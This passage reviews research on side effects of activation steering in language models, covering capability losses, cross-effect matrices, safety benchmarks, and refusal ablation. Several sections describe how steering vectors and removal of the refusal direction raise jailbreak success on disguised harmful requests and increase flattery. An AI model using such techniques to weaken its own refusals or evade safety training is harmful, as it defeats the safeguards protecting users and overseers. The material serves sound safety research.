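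Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors much as DiffMean does, and concluded in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that steering with them "minimally reduces capabilities". They gave Llama 2 13B Chat ten MMLU questions from each subject, cut down to two options each. Without steering, the model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. Steering toward or away from seven behaviors produced averages between 0.57 and 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Steering away from hallucination produced the lowest average and removed almost half of that margin.

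Steering strength explains part of the gap between these reports and the later ones. Panickssery and colleagues avoided large multipliers because the multipliers made freely written text worse, so their MMLU results apply only to mild steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 behaviors, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures. As the strength increased, the target behavior became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance steadily fell. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. If the steering average includes the highest strengths, it exaggerates the harm from a well-chosen setting.

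Damage can also appear suddenly as steering gets stronger. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models toward shorter reasoning. The reasoning became 12% to 30% shorter at best, and at greater strengths the models abruptly stopped producing any text. The safe range differed between models. Mistral 7B worked normally only at strengths between −4 and 4, while Qwen2.5-7B worked normally between −40 and 40.

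Results also depend on the steering method, and Auto Steer may not represent other methods well. SteerScope includes two simpler methods based on sparse autoencoders, and both did badly. On the larger Gemma model, one of them raised concept expression by 0.199 and lowered relevance by 0.303, while A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.410 and lowered relevance by 0.198. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy.

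The choice of test may matter most. In many versions of MMLU, the model reads a question once and the researcher compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model never writes anything. When a model writes a long answer, steering affects each new token, and early mistakes carry over into later steps. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength when they steered only the last token, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered every token. The test that Panickssery and colleagues used may also have missed damage, because they added the vector only after the user's prompt and scored a choice between two letters.

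Bhandari and Wade therefore switched to GSM8K, which required the models to write out their reasoning. Steering the sentiment of three models lowered their scores by 2 to 5 percentage points, usually at a strength that produced half the maximum effect. This supports the view that moderate steering can do fairly little damage, although the experiment's rules would have excluded any setting that lowered scores by more than 10 points. Good results on some tests also don't guarantee good results on others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose settings to protect three other benchmarks, but GSM8K scores still fell by an average of 10.24 points.

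### The models and the judges

All of these experiments used open models, most of them small and none of them recent. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies generally do not give outside users. The results show no clear trend with model size. Auto Steer did less damage to the 70B Llama model than to the 8B one, but Sprejer and colleagues note that the default strength may have been milder for the larger model. The combined side effects of A-PSR were about the same on both Gemma models.

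Other language models assign many of the scores, including SteerScope's efficacy score and four of its eleven side-effect scores. Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier check for AxBench, in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another human rater, but the people did not agree very closely. This uncertainty affects the language results most, because they depend entirely on GPT-4o-mini's grades. The loss of MMLU accuracy under Auto Steer does not depend on a judge, since each question has a known answer.

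## How steering one behavior changes others

Steering can change how a model behaves toward users without changing its scores in arithmetic and general knowledge. The model may ask fewer questions, express less doubt or give unrequested advice. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied how common such changes are by steering dozens of behaviors one at a time and measuring the effect of each on a fixed list of 67 behaviors.

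The list covers seven areas, including coding, tutoring, customer support and safety. The behaviors include taking initiative, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. Ong and colleagues arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. They made one matrix for each of three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B).

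### Computing one entry

One entry gives the effect of steering toward thoroughness on uncertainty disclosure, which is how openly a model states its confidence and the gaps in its knowledge. Computing it took five steps:

1. **Build the vector.** Ong and colleagues took the average difference in activations, at one middle layer, over about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair written to bring out thoroughness and the other to suppress it.
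2. **Find the usable strengths.** They looked for the widest range, in both directions, over which the text did not become repetitive and its perplexity rose by no more than 20%.
3. **Generate responses.** They used 96 prompts, 16 of each of six kinds: vague requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The model answered each prompt four times at each of five strengths, which makes 1,920 responses.
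4. **Score them.** Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response for uncertainty disclosure on a scale from 1 to 4. It also rated the other 66 behaviors, so the same responses filled the whole row.
5. **Fit a line.** For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. They averaged the 96 slopes and multiplied by the width of the range.

As a formula, the effect is

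Δ = w · (β₁ + β₂ + … + β₉₆) / 96,

where β is the slope for one prompt and w is the width of the range. Suppose the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04, so that w is 0.08. If the score for one prompt rises steadily from 1.8 to 2.2, the slope for that prompt is 0.4 / 0.08 = 5. If the average slope over all 96 prompts is 3, the effect is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 points. This covers the whole range from steering away from thoroughness to steering toward it, so the change from the unsteered model to either end is about half as large.

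The variety of prompts matters because a behavior can change only on prompts that might elicit it. For example, a request for a short story rarely gives a model reason to refuse.

Some steering vectors did not reliably change the behavior they targeted. Ong and colleagues excluded these vectors from the rows but kept their target behaviors in the columns, since steering another behavior could still affect them. That left 52 steered behaviors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen.

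### How common the side effects were

Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a statistically significant effect, with the expected share of false positives limited to 5%.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average side effects per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median significant effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
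| Share of significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Most of the effects were small, with a few exceptions. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points, more than a third of the rating scale's range. Steering toward minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points. The number of side effects also varied widely. On the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

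For comparison, vectors in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This suggests that the side effects come from what the vectors represent, not from simply disturbing the model. But the comparison covered only six entries, and a stricter test would use control vectors that match the real ones in more than strength.

The matrix is less informative about effects on rare inputs. If steering moved a score from 1 to 4 on one prompt and changed nothing on the other 95, the entry would be only 3/96, or about 0.03. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was between 0.10 and 0.12. It could therefore fail to detect that a vector made the model give dangerous instructions in response to one request in a hundred.

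The scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second judge from another developer, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored some of the responses, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. The evidence that people would agree with the judge is much weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviors by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. These ratings reached the planned correlation of 0.70 with the judge's for only four behaviors, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. For the other 11, the two judges may agree because they rate by similar criteria that a person would not use.

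Even a perfect judge would miss some losses of skill, because most of the ratings measure how a model answers rather than whether the answer is right. A response can score highly for explaining its code clearly even if the code doesn't work.

### Longer answers and shorter answers

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix, with initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end and brevity and punchy writing at the other. Steering that increased one group tended to decrease the other. After putting all the measured behaviors on the same scale, Ong and colleagues estimated that each matrix contained only about five patterns of comparable weight, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled versions of the same numbers.

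Much of this pattern concerns the length of the answers. How strongly a steered behavior followed the pattern correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much the steering lengthened or shortened the answers. It seems more likely that longer answers really do contain more examples and suggestions than that the judge just gives them higher marks for length. Ong and colleagues used unsteered responses to estimate how length affected each score, then removed that effect from the scores of the steered responses. The pattern still explained between 71% and 76% of the variance.

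The count of 22 to 33 side effects per vector therefore overstates the number of separate problems, since many of them are the model writing longer or shorter answers. But for 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the change remained after Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern. Most of the effect on four core safety behaviors also remained on the Gemma models, while on Qwen the main pattern accounted for about 60% of it, so checking the length of a steered model's answers can't replace checking its safety.

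### Effects that reverse

Two behaviors can affect each other differently depending on which one is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because thorough answers include caveats, but an answer full of caveats contains less about the subject.

Among pairs of behaviors where steering each one significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, or 187 pairs across the three models. A stricter test of both effects together confirmed this result for 174 of the 182 pairs that had enough data.

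Cosine similarity cannot predict these reversals. Researchers often use it to compare steering vectors, expecting similar vectors to have similar effects. But it is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for how steering A affects B and how steering B affects A. When those effects have opposite signs, the prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

Ong and colleagues tested how well similarity predicted the effects of held-out behaviors. Plain cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen. They also tried variants, such as one that corrects for all the vectors pointing in roughly the same direction. The best variant for each model explained 19% to 23% of the variance, but no single variant was best on every model, and a user could identify the best one only by measuring the side effects first.

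Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. Any square matrix can be split into a part that is the same in both directions and a part that changes sign when the direction is reversed. In these matrices, the sign-changing part made up 35% to 41% of the total squared effect. An ideal symmetric measure could therefore have captured around 60%, far more than any of the measures did. The rest of the failure must come from what cosine similarity leaves out, including how later layers respond to the shift.

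The shortcut has also served as a safety check. If a new vector has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction, a developer might conclude that it will not affect refusals. In the three matrices, the correlations between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. These figures are uncertain because there were only about 50 vectors per model, so Ong and colleagues could not show that the true correlation is zero. They could rule out a positive correlation above 0.19, and even a correlation of 0.19 would be too weak for a useful check.

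In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering vectors consistently changed how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeeded, especially simple ones built from templates. Ong and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their result doesn't show whether similarity to the refusal direction predicts jailbreak success any better than it predicts refusal of borderline requests.

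### Forecasting side effects without steering

Measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 steered responses per model, so Ong and colleagues looked for a way to predict a new vector's side effects from unsteered responses. They used between 1,288 and 2,039 of these per model.

Their method treats the steered behavior and the measured one differently. The steered behavior has its steering vector, v. The measured behavior has a probe, r, which is a list of weights for estimating the judge's score from an activation four or five layers later. A matrix W, fitted to the same unsteered responses, predicts how activations change between the two layers. The forecast for the effect of behavior A on behavior B is

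(W v_A) · r_B.

The sign indicates whether B should increase or decrease. Unlike cosine similarity, this formula can give opposite signs for the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A. For example, suppose W changes nothing, and let v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). The forecast effect of A on B is then 0.5, and that of B on A is −0.5. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no effect either way.

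Ong and colleagues tested the method only on the behaviors with reliable probes, between 37 and 46 of the 67. For the 10% of effects it forecast to be largest, the method predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

Cosine similarity did almost as well on this test. For its own largest predictions, it got the direction right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the differences from the new method were not statistically significant. The new method's clearer advantage is that it covers more behaviors, because cosine similarity also requires a working steering vector for the affected behavior. The new method was also better at ranking the full set of effects from most positive to most negative. For newly steered behaviors, its average rank correlation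 with the measured effects was between 0.35 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. But Ong and colleagues had tuned one setting using measured effects of other behaviors. With that setting fixed in advance, the correlation fell to 0.27 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.33 on Gemma-3-12B.

The forecasts were worse at finding the largest effects. The top tenth of forecasts included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, although the predicted direction was right for at least 90% of those. A much simpler rule did better. For each vector, it picked the five behaviors that had changed most under other vectors, and 42% to 54% of these picks were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecasts. Some behaviors change under almost any steering, so a developer who has already measured several vectors will know which behaviors to check. A developer who hasn't measured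 any can use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

### SteeringSafety

Ong and colleagues steered many behaviors with one method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered fewer behaviors but compared five methods, and relied more on questions with known answers. Their benchmark combines 18 datasets into nine safety perspectives:

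- refusal of harmful requests;
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group;
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question;
- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts or goes beyond a supplied text;
- extrinsic hallucination, which has no support in the prompt or the training data;
- social behaviors, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations;
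- reasoning;
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and subtle distortion of a user's opinion;
- normative judgment, which covers simple moral questions and political views.

They steered the first five and measured the effects on all nine in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They aimed to remove refusal and to reduce bias and hallucination.

DIM is directional ablation, and ACE is a variant that resets the component along the ablated direction to its average in examples without the behavior. The other three methods add a vector. CAA, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, adds a difference between average activations. PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most, and LAT does the same for differences between randomly paired activations, at several layers. In the standard setup, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting whose average KL divergence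 on harmless instructions exceeded 0.1.

Entanglement summarizes the side effects as the square root of the average squared change on all the datasets outside the steered perspective. Suppose two scores change by +10 and −10 percentage points and two others stay the same. The average change is zero, but the entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7 points. Squaring prevents gains and losses from canceling, which they can do in SteerScope's combined score, but entanglement does not measure whether the model became safer.

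The clearest side effects were these, as differences from the unsteered model:

- Scores for social behaviors fell by up to 76 points. Removing refusal consistently worsened flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation.
- Removing refusal lowered accuracy on simple moral questions by up to 26 points. The loss was severe on Llama and negligible on Qwen.
- Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25 points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model. When the aim was to reduce intrinsic hallucination, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right.

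The sizes of the political shifts are uncertain. The abstract of *SteeringSafety* on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted it, gives 21 points to the right and 19 to the left. Either pair of figures implies that a developer trying to make a model more accurate could change its politics without noticing.

These results are extremes from dozens of combinations of model, method and goal. On average, entanglement for social behaviors and normative judgment was above 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. Each test of social behavior has only about 110 prompts, so a 5-point change means that GPT-4o's verdicts, which were used to score the responses, differed on five or six prompts. The averages are therefore less certain than the largest losses.

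Steering also had side effects when it failed at its main purpose. On Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average while changing other behaviors. Two methods with the same goal could also have opposite side effects. On Llama, both CAA and PCA substantially reduced extrinsic hallucination, but PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA increased it. A test of one vector is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both are meant to change the same behavior.

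Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2 points in every case. This appears to conflict with the large MMLU losses under Auto Steer. The difference may come partly from the filter, which excluded the more disruptive settings. The test format may also have contributed, since Siu and colleagues let the models generate only one token per multiple-choice question, so there was no written reasoning for steering to disrupt.

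## Tests on inputs unlike the training examples

Developers build a steering vector from one set of examples and then apply it to whatever users type. On new kinds of input, the vector may stop changing the target behavior, or it may keep its full effect on that behavior but lose specificity and start to disturb something else. These two failures need separate tests, because measuring the target behavior alone would not detect the second.

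### Whether the intended effect survives

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran an early large test of the first kind. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviors and opinions. For each set, they built a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. Even with no change in the prompts, the effect varied widely from question to question. In several sets, steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

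Part of this variation came from the answer format. The questions had two options, A and B, and Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that each letter was the target answer equally often. Some vectors still worked better when the target answer was A, and others when it was B. In sets with yes-or-no answers, the effect also depended on whether "yes" or "no" expressed the behavior. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not remove this bias either, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. A vector that depends partly on the format may have less effect in ordinary conversation, which has no lettered options.

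Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. To measure how well a vector transferred to a new prompt, they divided its effect under that prompt by the effect of a vector built with that prompt. A result of 1 means the original vector worked as well as the one built with the new prompt, even if the new prompt made the behavior harder to steer.

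Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones, but their effects were smaller on average, particularly on Qwen. For several behaviors, a reasonable change of prompt made the vector generalize badly. Vectors generalized best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem for steering, since people often use it to produce behavior that a model would not normally show.

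### One operating point under six conditions

A developer who has chosen an operating point is unlikely to adjust it for each new kind of prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore set each method's strength once, on ordinary questions, and kept it fixed under six conditions:

- a role for the model to adopt;
- a rule about what position the model should take;
- options labeled 1 and 2 instead of A and B;
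- questions in Chinese instead of English;
- questions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols;
- a vector built from only a small fraction of the examples.

Ding and colleagues scored each method by the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the target behavior. To pass the benchmark, a method had to change the behavior strongly and consistently on ordinary questions, lose no more than 2 percentage points on general tests, and keep at least 80% of its score in the worst of the six conditions. For steering toward refusal, they give full results for two methods, CAA and ITI, on four models. ITI takes its direction from a classifier. Of the eight combinations of method and model, none met the first requirement, four met the second, and one met the third.

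These failure rates depend heavily on how the benchmark defines success. Its first requirement includes a score of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15. All four combinations on Llama models reached 0.70, but they gained only 0.08 to 0.12 because the unsteered models already scored well. On Gemma-7B, both methods gained enough but reached only 0.58 and 0.64.

Whether a combination met the third requirement depended mostly on the Base64 questions, on which every combination scored between 0.46 and 0.51, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing between two options. A combination that had scored 0.77 on ordinary questions kept 66% of its score and failed, while one that had scored 0.58 kept 83% and passed. Any method that scored 0.70 or more on ordinary questions would fail if encoding reduced it to guessing, since 0.50 is only 71% of 0.70. Without the Base64 condition, seven of the eight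 combinations would have passed.

Ding and colleagues do not report how the unsteered models scored under the six conditions, so the models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. The milder conditions are more informative. The score was 98% to 104% of the original with vectors built from a tenth of the examples, 85% to 103% with questions in Chinese, and 77% to 103% with a rule about what position to take. On this task, the effect of steering toward refusal usually weakened but did not disappear.

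### Three kinds of specificity

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) asked what happens to everything else when the inputs change. They divide specificity into three kinds:

- **General specificity** is how well steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity** is how well it preserves behavior closely related to the target.
- **Robust specificity** is how well it preserves that related behavior under distribution shift.

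The main example is needless refusal. Chat models sometimes decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. Steering should make a model answer these requests without making it answer harmful ones. Control specificity here means that the model still refuses plainly harmful requests, and robust specificity means that it still refuses them when a user adds jailbreak wording.

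Goyal and Daumé III reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general specificity, usually of fluency or benchmark scores. Only two included even a partial test of control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

DiffMean was compared with four other methods. LinearProbe adds the weights of a classifier that separates examples with and without the desired behavior. SSV trains a vector to make the desired responses more probable, and ReFT-r1 trains one both to do this and to separate the examples. PartialOR instead uses directional ablation. It finds a direction for needless refusal, subtracts part of what that direction shares with justified refusal, and ablates the rest.

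The experiment gave these methods a good chance of preserving safety. PartialOR separates the two kinds of refusal by design, and Goyal and Daumé III gave the other four methods training examples of the model refusing harmful requests. They also chose the strength and position of each intervention to increase answers to harmless requests while limiting answers to harmful ones.

### Safety on disguised requests

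To test robust specificity, Goyal and Daumé III combined 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial prompts from a public collection. Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, rated the responses. A safety score of 1 means Llama Guard 2 found no harm.

The table gives each unsteered model's score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods. The harmless requests are the kind that models often refuse.

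| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plainly harmful requests | Safety on disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84; +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.97; −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55; −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84; +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.88; −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60; −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68; +0.16 to +0.32 | 0.95; −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92; −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63; +0.09 to +0.18 | 0.92; +0.04 | 0.60; −0.16 to −0.10 |

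The models mostly continued to refuse plainly harmful requests. The significant losses were 0.10 with LinearProbe on Llama 8B and 0.07 to 0.08 with three methods on Llama 3B. But the safety score on disguised requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. On Llama 8B, it fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, a drop of 0.19 to 0.30. Goyal and Daumé III report this as a drop of 35% to 55% relative to the baseline.

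The smallest loss of safety, 0.05, came from SSV on Qwen, but this vector also reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share of harmless requests the model answered rose by only 0.04. On Llama 8B, LinearProbe caused both the largest increase in answers to harmless requests and the largest loss of safety, while SSV caused the smallest of each.

SSV on Qwen was the only combination with a significant loss of general ability. However, the tests could have missed smaller losses because each used 500 questions. Goyal and Daumé III found that even falls of 0.08 on MMLU were not significant. GSM8K could not have detected any loss in Gemma, which scored zero before steering, mainly because it did not follow the required answer format. Under more lenient marking, its score also changed little after steering.

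Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples gave little protection. Four methods lowered Llama 8B's safety on disguised requests by 0.27 to 0.32 without these refusals and by 0.19 to 0.30 with them.

### Why disguised requests are more vulnerable

Goyal and Daumé III looked for an explanation in the models' activations. In Qwen, adversarially worded harmful requests produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than plainly harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could therefore also make it more willing to answer adversarially worded harmful ones. An input-dependent method that uses the same activations to decide when to steer could mistakenly apply the vector to these harmful requests too.

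This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The plots show only the two dimensions along which the activations vary most, so groups that overlap there could still be separate in other dimensions. The overlap also doesn't prove that steering weakens safety for this reason.

Another possible reason would apply even without overlap. The same shift in a logit changes a probability near 50% much more than one near zero. If a model almost never answers a plainly harmful request but answers a disguised one about half the time, steering will change its response to the disguised request far more. Llama 8B's unsteered safety scores, 0.97 for plainly harmful requests and 0.55 for disguised ones, are consistent with this. But these scores are averages, and a model could also score 0.55 by almost always refusing some disguised requests and almost always answering others.

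### Misleading text in question answering

In their second experiment, Goyal and Daumé III steered the same four models to follow a supplied document more closely when answering questions. Models sometimes answer from what they learned in training instead, even when the document contains newer information.

One question was who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The correct answer is Arkansas, but the supplied text named Duke, and the steered model was supposed to answer Duke. To test control specificity, Goyal and Daumé III asked questions without supplying any text. To test robust specificity, they supplied text on a related subject that did not answer the question, such as a sentence about Kentucky winning in 1996.

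On Llama 8B, steering increased the proportion of answers that followed the supplied text from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57. Without any text, accuracy started at 0.49 and changed by between −0.06 and +0.03. With irrelevant text, accuracy fell by between 0.21 and 0.25 from a baseline of 0.46. The other three models had lower baselines and lost most of their accuracy. Qwen's fell from 0.25 to between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the method.

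In one sense, the vectors had the effect they were trained to have. Every training question came with a text containing the desired answer or with no text at all, so the examples did not distinguish following a relevant text from following any text. A test set with the same two kinds of question would not have revealed the difference either.

### Vectors built for harmless purposes

A vector can weaken refusal even when it targets something else. Li and colleagues steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward traits not explicitly connected to refusal. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, with and without adversarial wording. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate of the attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without adversarial wording, the change was usually less than 15 points.

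A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering with its vector affected safety, and the vector's similarity to the refusal direction was a much better one. For one type of attack, this similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variance in how steering affected the success rate on five of the models, but only 2% on the smallest. Vectors that pointed toward refusal made attacks less successful, and at least one also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

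By contrast, Ong and colleagues found weak correlations between the same kind of similarity and refusal of borderline requests, even though both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B. The results may differ because the groups measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues also chose the type of attack with the clearest effect, and their statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, compared with about 50 for Ong and colleagues.

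Despite the strong correlation, Li and colleagues found that removing the component along the refusal direction from each vector reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% on the five larger models and 11% on the smallest. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so removing one leaves others in the vector. Later layers may also recreate the removed component.

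### Removing the safety cost

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026), two members of the same group, later argued that most of the harm to safety can be separated from the intended effect. Their method, CAST, searches for the harmful part of each steering vector instead of assuming that it lies along the known refusal direction. CAST then removes the vector's component along the direction it finds, as directional ablation does with activations, and rescales the vector to its original length.

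The search is designed to restore the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping the model's output close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the target behavior. The training prompts included three types of attack. Li and Kasneci then tested the corrected vectors on requests without adversarial wording, on those three types and on three new ones. The table gives average attack success across these seven conditions and three steered behaviors, and how much of the intended effect remained after correction.

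| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Corrected by CAST | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

The corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer than without steering, because the search rewards extra refusal as long as it stays within the limits. The refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous was at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered level. The method also worked on a vector for shorter answers, which had raised average attack success on Qwen 7B by 8.0 points. After correction, attack success was 12.3 points below the unsteered level, and the answers were just as short.

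This is good evidence that the harm many vectors do to safety is avoidable, but the separation is imperfect. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one vector on Llama 8B, refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 points and the target behavior reversed. Each vector also needs its own search, which takes about 90 minutes on one high-end processor for the smaller models. A shortcut is to average the directions found for three behaviors and remove the result from a fourth vector. This reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas a dedicated search lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

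Some damage remains after the correction. Li and Kasneci report that attack success, averaged over the three behaviors, stayed within 5 points of the unsteered level at every strength they tested. But at the highest strength, one corrected vector on Llama 8B still raised the success of one type of attack by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 for the original vector. The correction also does not restore lost abilities. On the same model, the original vectors lowered GSM8K scores by 5.6 to 6.8 points at normal strength, and the corrected ones lowered them by 6.2 to 7.2.

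Vectors designed to prevent needless refusals caused the losses that Goyal and Daumé III measured, but Li and Kasneci did not try CAST on such vectors. Separating the intended effect from the side effects may be hardest in this case, because the vectors are meant to reduce refusals.

### Why more test questions do not help

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training examples. Making it larger gives a more precise average for that source but no information about other inputs. On Gemma, all five methods for reducing needless refusals raised safety by 0.04 on plainly harmful requests but lowered it by 0.10 to 0.16 on disguised ones. A developer who tested only plainly harmful requests, however many, could have reported an improvement. An English-only test would also have missed the larger side effects that SteerScope found in other languages.

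Developers therefore have to choose which shifts to test, and a good result applies only to those. CAST's success against three new types of attack suggests that some protection carries over, but attackers have good reason to look for inputs that developers did not test.

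## What else changes when refusal is removed

Refusal ablation, which removes one direction from a chat model's activations, is a good test case for side effects because its target is narrow. If it changed only refusal, a modified model would behave like the original on any task the original never refuses. Many modified models are public, so researchers can check this by comparing them with the originals.

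### The 2024 claim of little loss

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported in 2024 that ablation had a minimal effect on other capabilities. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions, changed by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggested that this test touches on subjects that models learn to decline, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They also acknowledged that every measure they used to check the quality of the models' text was flawed.

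Part of the TruthfulQA loss was avoidable. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) compared two refusal directions in each of seven models. Removing the first, the usual difference between average activations, lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Removing the second, which they had chosen partly to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged, lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points. The second loss was smaller in every model, by 40% on average, so the damage depended on which direction was removed and not simply on the absence of refusals.

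### Where later capability tests disagree

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 24 versions of a 20-billion-parameter military model, each with a different amount of ablation, and a published modification of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table gives changes relative to the original score, so a 20% fall would take a score of 60 to 48. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

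| Test | Military model, range over 24 versions | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +1.9% to −21.8% | −17.1% |
| GSM8K | +1.2% to −1.7% | −18.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | +2.3% to −14.6% | −27.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU | −0.5% to −10.4% | −17.7% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | +0.2% to +8.8% | −8.0% |

In the military model, TruthfulQA scores fell by up to 21.8%, but GSM8K scores did not fall significantly in any version, and instruction following improved. The largest losses came with the heaviest ablation. FitzGerald and colleagues read answers that had changed from right to wrong and found that the reasoning was as long as before but contained more mistakes, with no obvious pattern to them.

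Gemma scored lower on all of these tests, including GSM8K. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found changes in GSM8K scores ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the implementation. A good arithmetic result for one modified model is therefore weak evidence about how the next will perform.

Gemma's scores on general tests fell by an average of 12.3%, even though its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.10 on the prompts used to calibrate the change. A version of the military model with the same divergence lost only 0.3%, but the comparison is not quite fair because that version still refused about as often as the original. Still, these results suggest that a model can stay close to its old predictions on simple prompts and get worse at hard problems.

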